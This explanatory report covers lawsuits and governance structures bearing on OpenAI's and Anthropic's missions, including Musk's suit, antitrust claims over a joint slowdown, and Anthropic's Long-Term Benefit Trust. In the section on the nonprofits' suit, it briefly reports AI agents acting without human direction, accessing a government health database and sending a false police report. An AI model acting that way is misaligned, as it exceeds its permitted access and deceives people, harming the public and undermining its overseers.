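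Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's control over directors and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. The committee's rights may be easier to weaken because they come partly from a private contract. OpenAI must promptly send California any material amendment to that contract and give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the state's approval.

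Selling new shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake, leaving the Foundation less able to block a director's removal. But a two-thirds vote is harder to organise among thousands of public stockholders than among a few large investors.

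## Lawsuits over AI companies' missions and slowdowns

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors don't use their powers, anyone else who wants to hold the company to its mission has to go to court. A court will hear them only if they have standing, the legal right to bring that claim. Elon Musk had standing to sue over OpenAI's mission, but he lost because he waited too long. In autumn 2026, outsiders sued several AI companies at once. One group objected that the companies' leaders had agreed to slow down, and another group objected that the companies had not stopped.

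### Musk's claims as a donor

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He sued in August 2024, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had turned the charity he funded into a closed, profit-seeking business. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. She refused in March 2025 because it was "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

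A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose rather than for a charity's general purposes. Musk said he donated to OpenAI on the conditions that it be open source and remain a nonprofit, while OpenAI said he had attached no conditions. In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided that this dispute needed a trial, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She let Musk pursue claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and two kinds of fraud.

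She dismissed two of Musk's three claims against Microsoft but kept the claim that it had helped OpenAI breach its duties. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her as saying that Musk had "considerable evidence" that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing. On this reasoning, an investor that knowingly helps a charity abandon its purpose can itself be liable.

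OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964, only the Attorney General could do so in California. That year the state's Supreme Court, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, extended the right to people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees, partly because attorneys general cannot police every charity. In 2005 an appeal court let a donor sue over a professorship of heart and chest surgery that UCLA had allegedly failed to fill on the agreed terms. Gonzalez Rogers relied on both cases and cited the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, which lists donors among those who may sue.

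Musk had paid most of the money through donor-advised funds, which legally own whatever donors put into them. OpenAI argued that he had given up any interest in the money by doing so. The judge disagreed, because he had advised the funds to support OpenAI and they had done so. The opposite rule would have stopped many other donors from enforcing the conditions on their gifts. But she is a federal trial judge interpreting California law, so other courts need not follow her.

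### Why Musk lost

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $134 billion and the court to remove Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* adds that he sought an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. If he had won, Musk, who had donated $38 million, might have achieved the change of leadership that OpenAI's own directors failed to make in 2023.

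None of this happened, because the jury found on May 18, 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The fraud claims had already dropped out of the case. The nine jurors took less than two hours to reject the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the related claim against Microsoft. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the case.

The time limits for suing were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. For the longer limit, the question was whether Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. He said he could not have understood its extent until 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, with its returns initially capped at $60 billion. OpenAI replied that Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit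 company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk knew the company existed, because he then asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped after the first question on their form, so they did not decide the main questions: whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke its terms, and what a court should do about it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts", and Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the verdict supports neither statement.

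Musk announced he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because the date his time to sue ran out was a question of fact (Fortune (2026)), and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even if he won, the appeals court would probably send the case back for another hearing without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

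The case also shows that a lawsuit can do little about a decision already under way. Musk waited 21 months for a verdict, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in the meantime. To stop a board in time, a plaintiff needs a temporary order early in the case, which Musk failed to get.

### Who else can enforce a charity's purpose

State attorneys general can sue without having donated anything or suffered any loss, because they represent the public's interest in charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also enforce the conditions they set for OpenAI's restructuring, which Not For Private Gain counts as 20 separate concessions. But both can decide not to sue, and members of the public generally cannot make them. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code allows the Attorney General to authorise someone else to sue over a charity's assets, so an outsider with strong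 evidence could ask for permission.

California's Attorney General also enforces SB 53, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain found that this framework omits a promise in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model once it reaches critical capabilities in hacking, AI research, or biology and chemistry. OpenAI might therefore avoid SB 53's penalties if it broke that promise.

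Other states can use their own laws against AI companies. The Florida Attorney General (2026), who has no special responsibility for OpenAI's charity, sued the company and Altman in June.

Other OpenAI donors could rely on Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning if they gave money for a specific purpose, but most would face the same time limits as Musk. A donor might argue that the October 2025 restructuring was a new breach that restarted the time limit. OpenAI would probably reply that the restructuring only continued changes made in 2019. Anthropic raised its money from investors, so it has no donors in a comparable position.

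Employees have no general right to enforce a charity's mission, even if they joined because of it. Those who own shares in OpenAI's public benefit corporation can sue as stockholders, but they must together hold at least 2% of the shares to claim that directors balanced its interests badly. Members of the public have the weakest position. The court in *Holt* let trustees sue partly because there are few of them, and it wanted to protect charities from harassment by everyone else.

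### The subscribers' suit over a joint slowdown

Customers can sue under a different body of law. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and they claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

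Their main evidence is that on September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support an international effort.

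Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors who merely behave alike have not necessarily made one. The September exchange is stronger evidence than similar behaviour because the leaders were answering one another. But a leader can endorse an idea without promising to carry it out, and the reported statements set no common pace, limit or date.

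Altman's reply could help either side. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, and Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The subscribers can present his reply as a decision to go ahead without legal protection. OpenAI can answer that building confidence in safety differs from agreeing to slow down.

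If the subscribers prove an agreement, good intentions may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's argument for a joint slowdown is close to the engineers' defence. Companies would have a better chance of defending a narrower arrangement, such as a shared safety test, if they could show that it made their products better.

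Antitrust plaintiffs can ask for three times their losses and for an order to end the unlawful conduct. *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that ChatGPT subscribers sought both from Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had raised prices by restricting OpenAI's computing power. No court seems to have ruled on their claim yet. Subscribers suing over a slowdown would find it hard to calculate their losses from models that arrived late.

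The subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors may generally lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. But Congress might not grant the exemption. Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would support one, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

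### Why a company that acts alone faces less risk

Section 1 does not apply to a decision that a company makes on its own. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down independently for safety reasons. Test decision A, holding back one's own AI, is therefore fairly safe under antitrust law, as long as the board has its own reasons and would make the same decision whatever its competitors did. For example, OpenAI did not need anyone's agreement to pause some training in August 2026.

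The legal risk increases if a board makes its pause depend on what others do. A company that offers to stop if its competitors stop is proposing an agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat an invitation to collude as unlawful even if nobody accepts. This is a problem for safety, because a board may be willing to pause only if its competitors do too.

The OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, a form of test decision B, raises the same difficulty. OpenAI could lawfully leave the market on its own, but a deal in which one leading AI company stops competing with another is an agreement between competitors. The two companies would need to convince regulators or a court that the deal was lawful, even if their boards and investors approved of it.

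Test decision C includes refusing to supply a rival. A company may normally choose its customers, but section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits it from unlawfully gaining or keeping a monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that company lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the smaller company. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the outer limit of what section 2 prohibits.

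The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, set out the conditions in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). A refusal to deal can be unlawful if:

- the company ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement with its rival;
- its only conceivable reason is to give up profit now in order to exclude competition and earn more later;
- it already sells the same product to similar customers.

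Suppose an AI company sells access to its model to thousands of software developers and cuts off one that is building a competing model. The cut-off could meet the first and third conditions, but it would not meet the second if the company had a genuine safety concern. The developer would also have to prove that the company had a monopoly or was dangerously close to one, which is difficult while several companies offer models of similar quality.

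A company takes a greater risk if it pressures its customers to avoid the rival. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), a newspaper with a local monopoly refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station, and the Supreme Court found this unlawful. A joint refusal is also riskier, because if several AI companies agreed to cut off a reckless competitor, that competitor could sue them under section 1 without proving that any of them had a monopoly.

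### The nonprofits' suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to order AI companies to do what the subscribers say companies may not agree among themselves to do. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI as the other plaintiffs. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two SpaceX companies, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's public benefit corporation. Matthew Platkin, a former Attorney General of New Jersey, leads the nonprofits' case.

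The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they identify five practices as unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and developing AI that improves itself. They want an order freezing work on the most advanced models. A day after they sued, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

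The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own words. They quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also describe AI agents acting without human direction, for example by gaining access to an Australian government health database and sending a false report to Philadelphia police.

The nonprofits must establish standing before a court considers this evidence. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by spending money to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, though spending on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. Groups that already campaigned on AI safety may therefore qualify.

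The nonprofits' case on the law is harder. Plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge breaches of many other laws, which suits the hacking incidents. But no California statute bans research into AGI, and an executive who predicts a disaster has not admitted to breaking the law. Judges can also decline claims that would require them to set complex economic policy, as a freeze on frontier AI clearly would. The nonprofits have a better chance of getting a narrower order, such as one requiring safer conditions for testing AI agents.

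If they did win a freeze, it would override all five companies' boards, whatever their investors or mission guardians wanted. It would also avoid the subscribers' objection, because companies that obey a court order have not agreed with each other to slow down. But in the two cases, the courts could easily refuse to order a slowdown and also forbid companies to arrange one together. Each board would then have to decide alone whether to slow down and fall behind its competitors.

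### What a harmed rival could claim

To sue a company, a rival needs an injury that some law recognises, and which law applies depends on what the company did. The rival does not need to own shares in the company or have any interest in its mission.

| What the company did | Rival's likely claim | What the rival must show |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to supply it, acting alone | Monopolisation | Monopoly power and the conditions for an unlawful refusal |
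| Agreed with others to cut it off | Conspiracy under section 1 | An agreement that harmed competition |
| Bought an important supplier | Unlawful acquisition | Likely harm to competition, not just to itself |
| Persuaded a partner to break a contract with it | Interference with contract | The company knew of the contract and meant to disrupt it |
| Obtained its confidential research | Trade secret theft | The company knowingly obtained or used the secrets |
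| Broke into or damaged its computers | Computer fraud | Unauthorised access or damage, and usually a loss of at least $5,000 |

The first three rows describe forms of decision C, and the others are more typical of decision D, unlawful interference. A rival would rarely have a claim against a company that only campaigned for binding limits on the whole industry, because the law protects lobbying.

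Musk's AI company, xAI, has already tried two of these claims against OpenAI. It accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through former employees, and a federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case on June 15, 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer to take the secrets. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Lin did not allow another attempt, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

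Its antitrust suit has lasted longer. The company sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over ChatGPT's inclusion in the iPhone, and alleged that Apple had favoured ChatGPT over Grok in its app store, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. It settled with Apple in September 2026 but kept pursuing OpenAI, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports. Apple separately sued OpenAI in July over trade secrets related to consumer hardware.

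The failed trade secret case depended on what OpenAI knew. Knowledge would be easier to prove if a board had voted for the interference. A rival whose systems were attacked might also notice before any stockholder did, and could ask a court for an emergency order within days.

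## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

No charity controls Anthropic, so its founders created a mission guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose directors. Stokel-Walker reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and new voting rules came with the listing. By then the Trust had existed for more than three years and had been choosing directors for about two and a half.

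### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic first planned for a guardian in 2021, when it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic revised the legal structure with law professors and outside lawyers, who looked for weaknesses in it. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds.

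Anthropic justified the design with an argument about externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company, but members of the public whom its models might harm cannot. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may consider such people, but they answer only to stockholders. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to also answer to someone who did not gain from its profits.

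Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design the trust's legal form as Anthropic's outside lawyers, and they explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. An ordinary trust serves particular people, such as a donor's children, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Delaware also permits purpose trusts, which serve a goal. The goal of this trust matches the balance that Anthropic's directors must strike, so its trustees have to consider profits as well as the mission. The OpenAI Foundation's directors, by contrast, serve only their mission.

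A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees. The trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. AI Lab Watch is a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices. Its author suspected a loophole that would let investors control the trustees, but later added in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that an independent person had called this a normal Delaware provision, relevant only if the Trust broke its own rules. Fried and Reiter classify the Trust as noncharitable, so the state attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit probably have no similar authority over it.

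The Trust has up to five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

### From one director to a majority

Under the 2023 charter, the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. The increases were due by May 2026 and May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic had raised enough money. Fried and Reiter give the funding milestones as $5 billion and $6 billion. Anthropic passed both long before the deadlines. AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the state and worked out in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the second seat was due in July 2024 and the third in November 2024.

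The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill. The charter prevented Anthropic from changing the number of seats without the Trust's consent, unless the Trust filled at least half of any new ones. The Trust got one of the two new seats, so its share of the board fell from 60% to 57%. Further additions under this rule could have reduced the Trust's majority but not ended it.

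The Trust was slow to fill its board seats. It had planned to choose its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the appointment of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. The Trust later added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In April 2026, seventeen months after gaining the right to choose a majority of the board, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

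| Date | Seats the Trust could fill | Trust-chosen directors in office |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| Early October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3, with one seat vacant |

Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). His resignation ended the majority, leaving three Trust-chosen directors among six. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for about five months the Trust's directors could not outvote the others on their own. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

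Sources also disagree about who the fourth Trust-chosen director was in April. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. By elimination, loops infers that it was Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and that common stockholders elected both Amodeis. If Fried and Reiter are right, the Trust's majority depended on one of the executives it was supposed to oversee.

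### Appointments, notice and advice

The Trust's strongest power was its control over these seats. Fried and Reiter read the charter as letting the Trust remove its directors at any time, with or without cause, although the unpublished trust agreement may have limited this. The trustees had no general power to run the company. Anthropic expected the board to make the important decisions and did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

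The directors chosen by the Trust could not always act alone, even when united. For some time, the charter let the investors' rights agreement list matters that needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred stockholders. The Trust's directors fell just short of that percentage, whether they held three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%). The list was secret, and Fried and Reiter point out that it could in theory have covered every major decision, leaving the Trust's directors able to block proposals but not pass them. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 dropped this rule, according to loops, though the investors' agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

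Anthropic also had to give the Trust five days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. loops reports that by October 2026 the company also had to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. If the board had decided to hand its best model to a rival, a form of test decision B, the trustees would have known beforehand. To stop the transfer, they would have had to persuade the directors or quickly replace some of them.

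The trustees' third role was to advise the board and executives, especially on the risks of AI. They could request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic could refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, for example, or if the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit.

The charter gave the Trust only narrow power to block company decisions. According to Fried and Reiter, the Trust could veto a change to Anthropic's stated public benefit, and other provisions protected its right to choose directors. They found no veto over mergers or sales of major assets, a veto that the OpenAI Foundation does have. Some reports credited the Trust with broader power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could block important company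 decisions.

Directors appointed by the Trust could vote down other proposals while they held a majority, but the board would then be making the decision. Anthropic (2026) calls the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but this check was also indirect, because the trustees could not have withheld a dangerous model themselves (decision A), only appointed directors who were willing to do so. An unpublished contract might have given the Trust further rights, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its listing, describes no general veto on its cover pages. It says that Class T stock has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, apart from electing and removing directors.

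### How stockholders could end the Trust's powers

From the start, Anthropic gave its stockholders a termination mechanism, which it calls a "failsafe" and Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also impose a change without the trustees' consent.

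Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the size of that majority. The charter that AI Lab Watch obtained does contain thresholds for changing the Trust's rights, which rose in November 2025. Stockholders could meet them in either of two ways:

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One combined vote | 75% of voting power | 85% of voting power |
| Separate votes, all required | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of Series A preferred stock and of other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of other voting preferred |

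Neither route counted non-voting preferred shares or the Trust's own stock. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch had worried that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to reach the threshold easily. That concern eased when it emerged that neither company held voting shares.

Investors would have found it hard to meet the later thresholds without the founders. The separate votes required the support of most of the founders' stock, and in the combined vote, holders of more than 15% of the voting power could block a change. Fried and Reiter cite figures from February 2026 showing that the seven founders together owned about 13% of the company. Their share of the votes was higher because some other shares had no votes. If non-voting shares made up more than about a seventh of the total, the founders could have blocked a change alone. The mechanism therefore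 gave the Trust some protection from outside investors as long as the founders supported it, but much less from founders and investors acting together.

Changing the Trust's rights in the charter also required the votes of at least 75% of the directors, or six on a seven-member board, so at least three of the Trust's four directors would have had to agree. If that rule had applied to every way of ending the Trust's powers, stockholders would hardly have had a failsafe against the trustees.

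The trust agreement might have offered stockholders an easier way to override the Trust. loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let them do so, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the Trust's own documents. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for important changes. That suggests the trust agreement used the same 75% and 85% thresholds, but it doesn't show whether directors also had to approve. Outsiders could not check without the trust agreement, and in May 2026 Fried and Reiter still described the required majority as unspecified. Outsiders also could not see the voting agreement between the Trust and other stockholders, which might have committed the Trust to appointing certain kinds of director.

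### Was the Trust too weak?

AI Lab Watch argued that the public evidence was consistent with the Trust losing its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked. The stockholders might never need to vote, because the trustees would know this and avoid a conflict. It also took the secrecy as a bad sign, since publishing a few percentages would have done Anthropic little harm unless they were embarrassing. It accepted that someone might need to step in if the trustees acted illegitimately, and did not argue that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

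The charter answered some of this criticism. AI Lab Watch found no major problem in it and considered that slightly encouraging, but its main concern, the secret trust agreement, remained. An 85% threshold is hard to reach when founders hold a large block of votes. However, the lower thresholds applied until November 2025, while the Trust was still filling its first seats, so trustees who expected a conflict would have had a reason to wait until the 85% threshold applied.

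Anthropic and its lawyers presented the mechanism as a way to correct mistakes in an experiment. Few organisations get a new form of governance right at the first attempt, and stockholders would have no remedy if badly chosen trustees could appoint their own successors forever. The thresholds rose over time because Anthropic expected to learn from experience and to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. These are reasonable grounds for allowing changes, but they did not require Anthropic to keep the thresholds secret.

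Fried and Reiter go further and see the mechanism as an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement. They think it reduces the risk of double trouble, because the threat of dismissal discourages Anthropic's trustees and their directors from acting unreasonably. They doubt that most investors would use the power if humanity were actually at risk, because investors would share the concern or fear public criticism and government intervention. They accept that the mechanism also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

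Their reassurance depends on investors recognising the danger. A guardian matters most when it believes a model is dangerous and the people who would profit from its release do not. OpenAI's directors faced a similar disagreement in 2023, when most of the staff rejected their judgment of Sam Altman. At Anthropic, a large majority of stockholders who sincerely thought the trustees were mistaken could have removed the trustees' powers without believing that this endangered anyone.

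### Evidence of influence

The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. This is the clearest reported example of the Trust supporting a mild form of decision A. It is unclear whether their advice changed the outcome of this major release, because Anthropic's executives may have preferred a limited release anyway.

Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that Anthropic had relaxed a safety commitment. The company had previously paused development of a model if it could be classified as dangerous, but said it would stop doing so if a competitor released a comparable or better model. The Trust did not prevent the change. The trustees may have agreed with it, and the directors they had chosen were not yet a majority of the board.

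The trustees also comment publicly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series on its progress towards its mission, ends with a commentary from the Trust. OpenAI had not yet provided anything similar, though the Trust's commentary appears in Anthropic's own publication.

The directors are the best evidence of how the Trust used its formal power. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan had all run large companies, and none was known mainly for work on AI safety. Narasimhan had got more than 35 new medicines developed and approved in a heavily regulated industry, and Anthropic presented this experience as relevant to releasing powerful technology safely. Such directors may be good at questioning executives and managing risk, but they would probably have to rely on others' technical judgment to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to train.

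### Who the trustees were

The five founding trustees had closer links to AI safety. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Jason Matheny led RAND, a research organisation with a long record in national security. Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl led global health and development charities, and Zach Robinson ran an organisation in the effective altruism movement. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Soon afterwards, AI Lab Watch complained that the Trust had not replaced either of them.

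Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had helped lead a state working group on advanced AI models. The trust then had three trustees: Cuéllar, Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July.

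Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee for about seven months. Trustees hold no stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who might later want a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Nothing public suggests that this incentive affected Cuéllar's decisions.

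Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, joined the Trust in October, and one seat remained empty. The four trustees had made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics, though the prospectus Anthropic filed that month still listed AI safety first among their areas of expertise. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

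That judgment seems fair. The trustees mainly choose directors, so experience of running institutions may help them more than technical knowledge, and they could ask Anthropic for expert help. But if the company's experts and executives agreed that a model was safe, the trustees of October 2026 had no specialist of their own who was well placed to challenge that conclusion.

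## Who controls Anthropic's board since the listing of November 2026

The Trust kept its main power, choosing four of the seven directors, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The founders gained control of the other three seats. Investors who bought shares at the offer price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026) have too few votes to change the result of any election unless the founders disagree among themselves.

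### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described five classes of stock in the October draft of its prospectus. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the final version split the votes in the same way.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
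| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote covers matters put to all stockholders, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. It does not affect the Trust's four seats. Between them, the founders and the Trust elect every director, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding their powers together as if they were percentages of one vote.

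Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, have no general vote. After the offering, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, both in Class N stock. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering. None of them can influence Anthropic through elections, though some can through supply and financing contracts.

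If a Class N holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes. Those votes come out of the existing 49.9%, so the sale dilutes other Class A holders but not the founders' majority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic also set aside about 5% of its stock, or 846.8 million Class N shares, for a Public Benefit Fund. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but they carry no general vote.

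### The founders' majority

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Anthropic justified the arrangement by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

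The share carries 50.1% of the general vote however much stock Anthropic issues. If every Class A holder voted the same way, they would have 49.9% and lose. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

Many technology founders keep control through special shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders with such shares commonly lose votes as they sell or donate them, but Anthropic's founders do not. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and according to Lichtenberg each could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

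For now, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A pause in AI development that halved the share price would cost each of them about $10 billion on paper, although four-fifths of that loss would fall on the causes they plan to support. The trustees would lose nothing, because they hold no stake.

The founders vote the Class F share as a group, and any four of the seven can decide how. If no majority can agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour of a candidate, the Class F votes would too, and the public's choice would win. A deadlock cannot easily happen while all seven founders take part in a yes-or-no vote, because one side must have at least four. It would require an abstention, a departure that leaves an even number of founders, or a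 choice between more than two options.

The group can also become much smaller without losing its majority. The Class F share lasts until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three remained, two who agreed could cast 50.1% of the general vote. From November 2036, ten years after the listing, the founders may choose to end their control early.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Companies once commonly used staggered boards like this to slow hostile takeovers. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A stock would probably need more than one annual election to fill the three seats, and the Trust would still choose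 the other four directors.

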